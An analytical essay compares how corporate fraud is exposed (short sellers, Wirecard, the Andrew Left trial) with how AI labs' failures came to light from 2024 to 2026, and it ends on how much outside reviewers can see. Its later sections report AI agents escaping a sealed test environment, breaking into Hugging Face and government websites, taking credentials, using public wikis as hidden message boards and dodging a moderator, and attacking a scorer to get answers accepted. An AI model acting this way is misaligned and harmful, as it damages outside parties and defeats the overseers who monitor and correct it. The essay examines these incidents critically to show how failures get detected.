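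The objection about mechanism is the most damaging. If lifting the rule barely changed the amount of short selling, it is hard to see why managers would have cleaned up their accounts. The dispute does not affect Karpoff and Lou's findings, because they did not use the experiment, but it does mean that the experiment cannot be treated as proof that short sellers keep companies honest.

### Attacks under a pseudonym

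The main academic case against activist short sellers comes from *Short and Distort* (2020), by Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts. He studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell when an article appeared and then quickly recovered. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or roughly $12 million per article.

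A rebound could mean only that investors overreacted, so Mitts looked for signs of intent. *Short and Distort* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), his summary of an earlier version, describes how he matched pseudonymous attacks with similar ones by authors who used their real names, from a set of 2,900 articles. The sharp reversals followed the pseudonymous attacks. He also found unusual trading in stock options around them. An option lets its holder buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, and it can turn a small, brief price movement into a large profit. Mitts infers that some authors bought options, published a misleading article and took their profits before the price recovered. Once investors caught on, an author could start again under a new name.

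Carson Block, the study's best-known critic, has a stake in the matter because he runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters. In 2022 he filed a 23-page rebuttal with the SEC. *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022) argues that Mitts's own data suggest investors largely believed the articles. Institutional Investor's *Muddy Waters Carson Block Takes on Short and Distort Author Josh Mitts* reports two more of his objections. The first is that almost 80% of the pseudonymous authors had not disclosed a short position, although Seeking Alpha requires authors to disclose any position they hold. Block also attributed nearly all of the rebounds to articles published around earnings announcements, when prices move a lot anyway.

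The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a manipulator is unlikely to disclose honestly, but it does show that Mitts had to infer who was trading. The second objection would be serious if it held up, because the rebounds are central to the finding.

Mitts has his own interests in this debate, since he has worked for companies that short sellers targeted, according to The Japan Times (2022). The newspaper also reports that weeks after publishing his analysis, he contacted Farmland Partners, a real-estate company, while an anonymous post questioning its solvency was depressing its share price. He told the newspaper that he was not opposed to short selling and that markets need "bears". Farmland sued the post's author, who retracted key claims in 2021. So at least some pseudonymous attacks are false, but the proportion is uncertain.

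People who criticise AI labs on forums often use pseudonyms too, and can change them just as easily. But they rarely have a trade that pays within hours if readers believe something untrue, so the danger Mitts describes depends mostly on the financial incentive.

### Telling an accurate report from manipulation

A report's accuracy is a separate question from whether its author is manipulating the market. An honest researcher can be mistaken, and a trader can publish true allegations while deceiving readers about his own trades.

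A sceptical reader can check a report's accuracy if it reproduces contracts, names subsidiaries and gives registry filings, but not if it relies on adjectives and an extreme price target. Manipulation is harder to detect from outside, because only brokers and investigators can obtain the trading records that would prove it. Readers can still check whether the author uses a real name, has a track record, discloses their position in the stock and says when they plan to close it. The share price is an unreliable test of whether a report was right, because a rebound shows that investors changed their minds, and investors are sometimes wrong for years.

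### What journalists add

A newspaper does not profit directly when a share price falls, and it publishes every story under the same name. But reporters often repeat what others have found. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) separates original reporting from this repetition. Miller studied 263 companies that the SEC had disciplined over their accounts. In a little under a third of the cases, he found press articles that raised the problem before the company or the SEC did.

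Some of the early articles came from a reporter's own investigation and analysis, while others repeated allegations from analysts, auditors or lawsuits. Share prices fell in response to the original work but not to the repeated allegations, which investors evidently knew about already. The business press did more of the original work, while general publications mostly repeated allegations. Journalists also favoured well-known companies and frauds that were cheap to investigate, so they were likely to overlook an obscure company with complicated accounts. AI labs' fame helps attract journalists' attention, but their long, technical system cards make them harder to investigate.

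Miller counted what journalists found, whereas *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines how companies behave after a local newspaper closes. It uses federal penalties for offences such as pollution and unsafe working conditions at factories, shops and other sites owned by listed American companies. After a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the severity of offences increased more than their number.

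Newspapers tend to close in places that are already struggling, where businesses may cut corners whether or not a paper closes. The researchers tested for this and concluded that local economic conditions did not explain the rise in violations. The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only violations that regulators caught, and regulators presumably catch fewer when no local reporter passes on readers' complaints. The result is about pollution and safety more than accounting, which arguably makes it more relevant to AI labs, whose critics also worry mainly about harm to people outside the company.

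### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, with a market value above €20 billion. It reported that much of its profit came from partner firms, which handled payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence and paid it a commission. The proceeds supposedly sat in accounts in Asia controlled by a trustee, so if the partners' business was invented, that profit and cash were too.

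Doubts about Wirecard dated back to at least 2008, when a German shareholders' association criticised its accounts. But people connected with the association turned out to have bet against the shares, which helped Wirecard present later critics as speculators.

In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series of posts on the newspaper's finance blog about inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts. In February 2016 two short sellers, Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl, published a long report under the name Zatarra that accused the company of involvement in money laundering. The share price dropped steeply but later recovered, and by 2018 it had multiplied. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, investigated the people behind the report for market manipulation. By the measures in Mitts's study, Zatarra would have looked like a typical bad actor, because it used a pseudonym, held a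 short position and targeted a stock whose price recovered. Zatarra was right that something was badly wrong at Wirecard, although its main allegation was different from the fraud that eventually caused the company's collapse.

The decisive evidence came from inside Wirecard. Pav Gill, a lawyer in its Singapore office, had helped start an internal inquiry into suspected forged contracts, and the company pushed him out in 2018. He and his mother took documents to journalists. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported the suspicions in Singapore, and soon afterwards it reported that an outside law firm had found signs of forgery and false accounting.

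BaFin responded by protecting the share price. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, citing a risk to market confidence. It was BaFin's first such ban for a single company, and many investors took it as official support for Wirecard's claim that it was under attack. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. It also asked the private body that then reviewed German company accounts to examine Wirecard's, but that body had few staff and little power to investigate fraud.

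The auditor, EY, had approved the accounts every year since 2009, and it approved them again in April 2019, after the Singapore stories. The *Financial Times* later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the large sums Wirecard claimed to keep there, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee. A letter from EY to the bank might have settled a question that outsiders had spent years investigating by harder means, but outsiders could not make the bank answer.

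In October 2019 the newspaper published internal spreadsheets and reported that many of the customers listed for one important partner had never heard of that partner. Wirecard had accused the paper of colluding with short sellers, but an outside law firm hired by the paper found no evidence of this. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the profits from the partner firms were real. In June EY refused to sign the latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. Markus Braun, the chief executive, has denied any part in a fraud.

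Wirecard collapsed a little over five years after McCrum's first posts and 17 months after the *Financial Times* published evidence of forgery. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020. BaFin's president lost his job in early 2021, and in 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

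Many of the short sellers who bet against Wirecard before 2019 lost money. Their financial interest gave them a reason to investigate, but it also gave the company and the regulator a reason to dismiss what they found. The *Financial Times* had no such interest but was accused of having one. It had more success because an insider gave it documents and its editors were willing to fund years of work on one story and accept the legal risk.

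### Fewer short sellers, and a conviction

Activist short selling has shrunk since then. Jim Chanos, who became famous for betting against Enron, announced in late 2023 that he was closing his main funds after years of rising share prices. In January 2025 Nathan Anderson closed Hindenburg Research, the best-known activist firm. He said the work had taken over his life and that no particular threat had led him to stop. By his count, regulators had charged nearly 100 people at least partly because of the firm's research.

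The short seller Hindenburg published a report in August 2024 on Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI. Jenkins's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reports that the company acknowledged an SEC subpoena in a November 2026 filing, on matters first raised in Hindenburg's report. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not show that the allegations are true. Jenkins also notes that the US government pays some short sellers whistleblower rewards while it prosecutes others.

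The prosecution of Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research, worries short sellers most. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. Prosecutors said he had made at least $21 million by trading against what he told the public.

In one of the main examples, Left praised a company. In November 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he bought options on the chipmaker Nvidia that would expire in three days. He then posted that Citron was buying and that he expected the shares, which were trading at about $144, to reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, with the price at about $150, he sold everything he had bought before the post, for a profit of at least $960,000.

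The government argued that Left had told half-truths. Its case did not depend on proving Citron's research false, and regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised, as the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains. Someone who volunteers his position and a target price, but not his plan to close it almost at once, leaves out the fact readers most need. Left had warned readers that he might trade at any time. In *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, an observer at the trial told Institutional Investor that prosecutors objected to the word "may" because Left knew that he would trade.

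Left calls the case an attack on free speech. Block argues that the judge borrowed the half-truth rule from a case about companies selling shares to the public, which owe investors more than a commentator does. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence".

So far, short sellers have changed what they publish only modestly. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and it now adds "possibly all". Such a warning does little harm to an honest researcher, and readers learn from it how long the author will keep money behind the claim. Losing funding would hurt short sellers more, and Institutional Investor reports that some investors in activist short funds are waiting for the outcome of Left's appeal before deciding whether to continue.

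That appeal cannot begin until the judge sentences Left. She postponed sentencing from August 31, and Left has since asked for a new trial. A prosecution witness, the finance chief of a company Citron had criticised, went on leave during an investigation into trading in that company's shares, though nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say the finance chief was the only witness to testify that Left had made outright false statements, and that the jury should have known about the investigation. The court scheduled arguments on the request for December 1, 2026, and sentencing for December 8. Left faces up to 25 years in prison.

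## Who has brought AI labs' failures to light so far?

Nobody has counted exposures at AI labs the way Dyck and colleagues counted corporate frauds. The table gives twelve well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026. They are not a statistical sample, so they can show how failures have come to light but not how often each route works.

As in the fraud study, the detector is whoever started the exposure, but here that can also be a lab that reports its own failure. Most of the cases are broken promises, omissions or accidents, and few resemble fraud. The accidents involve AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

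| Made public | What was hidden, missing or misstated | Who was first | From what information | What the lab did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had earned | Former employees, through Vox | Leaked contracts | Apologised, dropped the clause and released most former staff |
| January 2025 | OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it announced a record score | A contractor to the test's maker | Inside knowledge and a late note in the test's paper | The test's maker, Epoch AI, admitted it should have been more open |
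| April 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its version of a system card | Journalists | The missing document | Published a card about three weeks after the release |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on a leaderboard with a version the public could not download | Outside researchers | Meta's fine print and their own comparisons | Said it often tries out custom versions |
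| May 2025 | xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | xAI's published draft | Published a framework in August |
| February 2026 | OpenAI allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required | The Midas Project | The framework and the system card | Denied a breach and called its own wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face | Its own security logs | Admitted responsibility five days later |
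| July to September 2026 | Claude models broke into real computer systems in four cases during tests | Anthropic | Its own transcripts | Published an assessment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to share test answers | Researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale and colleagues | Public edits and server logs | Confirmed it and promised rules for disclosure |
| September 2026 | The same agents used more than ten other websites | Several independent investigators | Text that matched the wiki posts | Said a wider review was under way |
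| September 2026 | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics site | Australia's prime minister | A private notice from OpenAI | Said it had learned of the intrusion only in August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents accessed several US government websites without its knowledge | OpenAI | Its own review | Said it was notifying affected organisations |

### Contracts, scores and missing documents

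The earliest case began with a leak in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for some was worth millions of dollars.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some of them signed by Altman. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made his claim not to have known much harder to believe. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. An outsider probably could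 not have discovered any of this without a leak, because the contract forbade the people who knew about it to mention it.

Exposing the FrontierMath case also took somebody close to the project. Epoch AI, a research group, had built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's funding in a revised version of its paper at about the same time, but this exposed little. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of the funding only when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in January. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding earlier. It also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

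Exposing the other cases from 2025 required no inside information. In early April, TechCrunch, a technology news site, pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google replied that the release was experimental, and published a card in mid-April. xAI had published a draft safety framework in February and promised a revised one within three months. The Midas Project noticed when the deadline passed without one.

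Testing also helped expose the problem with Llama 4, which had ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the ranked model was an experimental chat version, and researchers who tried both it and the released version noticed that they wrote quite differently. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have been clearer about which version was ranked, and they changed their rules.

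### A charge built from two public documents

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January. The group had compared OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with what the company published about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had released the week before.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described the model as the company's first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic's earlier analysis, noted that cybersecurity is the only category in the framework where a high rating triggers safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw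 no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

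Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read it and thought it was clear. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, not in a document published alongside the model.

The autonomy question is harder for outsiders to judge. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it, because the rankings may measure something other than what the framework means by autonomy, and OpenAI's experts relied partly on judgments that outsiders could not examine. The group could find a mismatch between two documents without inside access, but it could not establish whether the mismatch was a breach.

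Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company may adopt almost any safety plan and change it at will, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Mission Local reported that even in September, state lawmakers called it unclear whether AI companies were following state law.

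### The victim that announced first

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

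The company's investigators examined more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. They had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines, but they still could not tell whose agents were responsible.

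The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not know that either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used credentials they found online to get into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

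The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network set off a security alarm on July 19. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and that its evidence included OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

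OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the people on call let the test continue. According to OpenAI's own report, staff found on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. Staff shut down the compromised installation, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

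If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the public might not have learned of the intrusion. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), stresses that OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That is true, but by OpenAI's timeline the company had by then known of its own role for about a day. The alarm that led OpenAI to the evidence did not depend on the announcement, so OpenAI might have discovered the attack anyway, a week late. It is much less certain that OpenAI would then have published anything. When it did disclose its role, the public already knew that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, and staying silent would have meant keeping a secret from a victim that was looking for the culprit. OpenAI's handling of another incident that summer also gives some reason to doubt that it would have disclosed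 the attack without that pressure.

### A forgotten wiki and a leak about who knew

After the Hugging Face attack, a small group of researchers began searching the web for traces of AI agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their method. They reasoned that an agent allowed only to read web pages might still find sites where requesting a specially written address would change a page. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of software with this weakness, and it suggested early wikis, including UseModWiki, a program more than twenty years old.

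One site running such software was DseWiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers. Agents began posting lists of links there on May 24, and a human moderator removed them on June 2, apparently as ordinary spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, most likely because their research tasks had a time limit and leaving each other answers saved time. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

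The researchers found more than 15,000 edits. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen those names, but the researchers also had stronger evidence from server logs. The logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

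Reuters relied on insiders to find out what OpenAI's management knew, because public data could show only what the agents did. Two people told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation of such behaviour. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the report before publication.

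OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's statement did not address what OpenAI had known or when. OpenAI argued that the wiki incident was another example of a kind of misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company agreed it was "past time" to define a standard.

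Willison doubted that OpenAI had attempted a cover-up, since hiding something would make no sense when the evidence was on public websites. The objection has some force, but the evidence had been there all summer without anyone connecting it to OpenAI, and a company loses nothing by keeping quiet while nobody is looking. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

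The best evidence on timing may be the date of an incident report about the wiki that OpenAI sent to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received the report but would not say when. EU rules give providers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the worst ones, although The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents does not fit the reporting categories neatly. If OpenAI filed before September 4, it had told a regulator what it had not told the public, but if it filed later, the insiders' account would suggest that it waited until it was caught.

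### More websites, and some governments

The researchers published their data, which allowed others to join in. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave it to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing more sites. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had each found traces on other sites by September 9, including a wiki for a high school chemistry course and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Some investigators matched identical strings of text, while others searched for the obscure questions the agents had been trying to answer, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa.

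OpenAI would not give Reuters its own count. It said its review had so far found nothing matching the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, told the reporters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

The same review led to the Australian case, in which an agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August but did not notify the Australian government until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on September 23. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports that the agent could read non-public files and write files to an internal server. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company replied that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file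 names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's own investigation had found no exposure of personal information either, but Albanese said the agent might have reached three other government systems.

Two days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also been active on US government websites. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), a republished *New York Times* story, names the education and commerce departments and the SEC, and reports that the incidents happened without the company's knowledge. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

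Other labs were also looking through their records. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's case is the clearest example of a lab volunteering bad news, because nobody outside had accused it of the break-ins it disclosed. But the Hugging Face attack had given every lab a reason to check and to speak before somebody else did. Many of the companies in the fraud study likewise disclosed their own misconduct only in a crisis.

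### Where critics and reporters were wrong

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, made an understandable mistake about what had powered the agents. It said they might have used a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an openly available model without restrictions, but the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The wrong guess did little damage because Hugging Face had said clearly that it did not know.

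Many news stories then said the attack was an attempt to steal the test's answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, relays a correction from METR and Redwood Research, which had examined the agents' messages in METR (2026). According to the correction, the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the answers as legitimately found. OpenAI shares some of the blame for the simpler version, because it wrote in its own account that agents expected Hugging Face to hold solutions relevant to their tasks.

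Some of the language in the coverage was too strong. Reuters first called the wiki episode a hijacking and a "breakout", but wrote five days later that the agents' behaviour on the other sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. The researchers had also found attempts to tamper with the German site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered an attempted hack. OpenAI disagreed. Nolan's account also went further than the Reuters report of September 4. She wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, while Reuters had described officials keeping the incident secret and colleagues resisting a wider inquiry.

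Headlines about governments could also mislead. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put data access and an attempted break-in in the same headline. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the information from the SEC's websites was publicly available, and that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials or changes to SEC data. Trying to break into a website is more serious than reading public pages. A reader who saw only that OpenAI's agent had "hacked Australia's Medicare website" might also imagine stolen medical records, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found that any were stolen.

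Counts of affected websites varied widely. One investigator counted 18 previously unreported sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, but Reuters could not verify every claim. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers had found likely activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Investigators working separately largely agreed on a core group of sites, so the claim that more than ten were affected is well supported, but the higher totals are less certain.

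Some reports also got the dates wrong. Fortune (2026) placed the Hugging Face attack in August instead of July. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki episode to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the same episode in spring 2024. Anyone who counted incidents from that database would have counted this episode twice, both times in the wrong year. Databases used in fraud research have the same kind of fault.

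Labs have denied some serious accusations. When Llama 4 came out, an anonymous post accused Meta of training the model on test questions. Meta denied it, and the post offered no proof. Fortune changed the headline of its story on GPT-5.3-Codex to make clear that OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's accusation, and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story.

None of these errors overturned a main finding in the table. But the table, like a list of proven frauds, mostly contains accusations that held up, so it cannot show how often critics of AI labs are wrong.

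### How the pattern compares with finance

The labs themselves were the first to reveal the failure in two of the twelve cases. Outside researchers and watchdog groups revealed five, former employees and contractors two, victims two, and journalists one. These counts depend on a few debatable decisions. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion and told the Australian government about it, so one could credit the company instead of the prime minister. The German wiki and the other websites could also count as one case, since the same swarm of agents used them all.

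The fraud study has no separate category for volunteer researchers and watchdog groups. The nearest equivalents are stock analysts and short sellers, who also work largely from public information but are paid for it or profit from it. In AI, people motivated by a cause or by curiosity do much of this work. The search for the agents' websites suited them because anyone could do it from home, a find took hours or days instead of months, and each new site gave the next person more text to match.

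Auditors, the SEC, short sellers, stock analysts, shareholders and law firms together exposed 79 of the study's 152 external cases. None of them was the first to expose any of these ten AI lab cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their cases came out, so nobody could bet against them on the stock market. Google and Meta were publicly traded, but a late model card or a flattering leaderboard entry is unlikely to move the share price of such a large company.

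Independent evaluators, the closest thing AI labs have to auditors, were not the first to bring failures to light either, and tended to get involved once a problem was known. The nearest exception is Anthropic's fourth break-in, which the company found while preparing files for the evaluator METR. Government testers have reported one incident of their own. According to the law firm Steptoe, agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them running Claude Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board. But this happened in the institute's own tests, so a lab had not hidden it.

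The first-mover rule understates what employees and journalists contribute. The insiders who spoke to Reuters get no credit for the wiki because the researchers had found it independently, yet only the insiders could reveal that managers had known. The researchers' report might also have had far less effect if Reuters had not published it.

Victims play a larger role in exposing failures here than in finance, where clients and competitors exposed fewer than one fraud in twenty. False accounts can harm investors for years without their noticing, but an agent that breaks into a server leaves a record on somebody else's machine. As in the fraud study, people detect what they come across in their ordinary work. However, they may not understand what they have noticed. DseWiki's moderator was deleting the agents' posts three months before anybody publicly identified the agents, and Hugging Face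 needed OpenAI's help to learn who had attacked it.

Outsiders reading labs' published documents have found missing reports, overdue promises and possible breaches of a framework, but in these cases they did not find incidents that a lab had kept out of its documents. Such incidents came to light through victims, public traces, insiders or the lab itself. When a failure stays within a lab's own network, only insiders or the lab can reveal it. For example, Axios reported that in July OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. The public knows this because OpenAI disclosed it in its August report.

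OpenAI accounts for eight of the twelve cases. It may have had more failures than its competitors, but more people were also looking for them. After the Hugging Face attack, volunteers searched the web for names and phrases used by one swarm, so they found more traces of that swarm. Nobody has searched as intensively for traces of every lab's agents, so there is no comparison group like the one in the Arthur Andersen study.

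## How much are outside reviewers allowed to see?

Outside reviewers can find a failure inside a lab's own network only if the lab lets them look. Labs vary widely in how much they show. Most critics read public documents, but by October 2026 a team of evaluators had company computers and workspace at Anthropic. The table lists the levels of access in between.

| What the reviewer can use | Claims the reviewer can test | What the reviewer still cannot tell |
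|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the lab published what it promised, and whether its documents agree with each other | Whether the documents are accurate |
| The product, as customers get it | How the released model behaves and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without safeguards |
| The model with safeguards off | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | Why it succeeds, fails or refuses |
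| The model's written reasoning | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or suspicion of a test | How the lab itself uses and monitors the model |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the lab's reports match its own data, and what happened in an incident | What is in records the lab did not offer |
| Continuous presence in the company | Whether the lab follows its policies from week to week | What the lab deliberately hides |

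### From the product to the company

Anyone can try a lab's products, but safety frameworks mostly concern what a model is able to do, and the safeguards on a released product hide that. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, a tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could explain it without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how often a customer can query a model may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

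Testers need a model's safeguards off to measure what it can do. A lab can disable its classifiers, the separate programs that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse. This access also helps outsiders check the lab's own figures, because results reported only with safeguards on make the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around them.

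Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, may be refusing, or may have noticed the test and held back, and the final answer can look the same in each case. A tester can use the reasoning to tell which it was, provided that it reflects what actually drives the model's behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues call all of this black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the tester a full view of the model's workings, including the internal signals that researchers examine for signs of dishonesty. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average,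 a black-box tester has a 37% chance of not seeing it in 10,000 tries. Access to the probabilities would let the tester calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Even deep access to a model doesn't show reviewers what the company does with it. For example, they needed Anthropic's records to estimate how much AI had sped up its research, because the scores of public models were not enough. According to Lorica, METR's evaluators examined staff surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. This let them test whether Anthropic was progressing faster simply because it was training its models with more computing power. They were confident that this did not account for the acceleration, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to help from AI.

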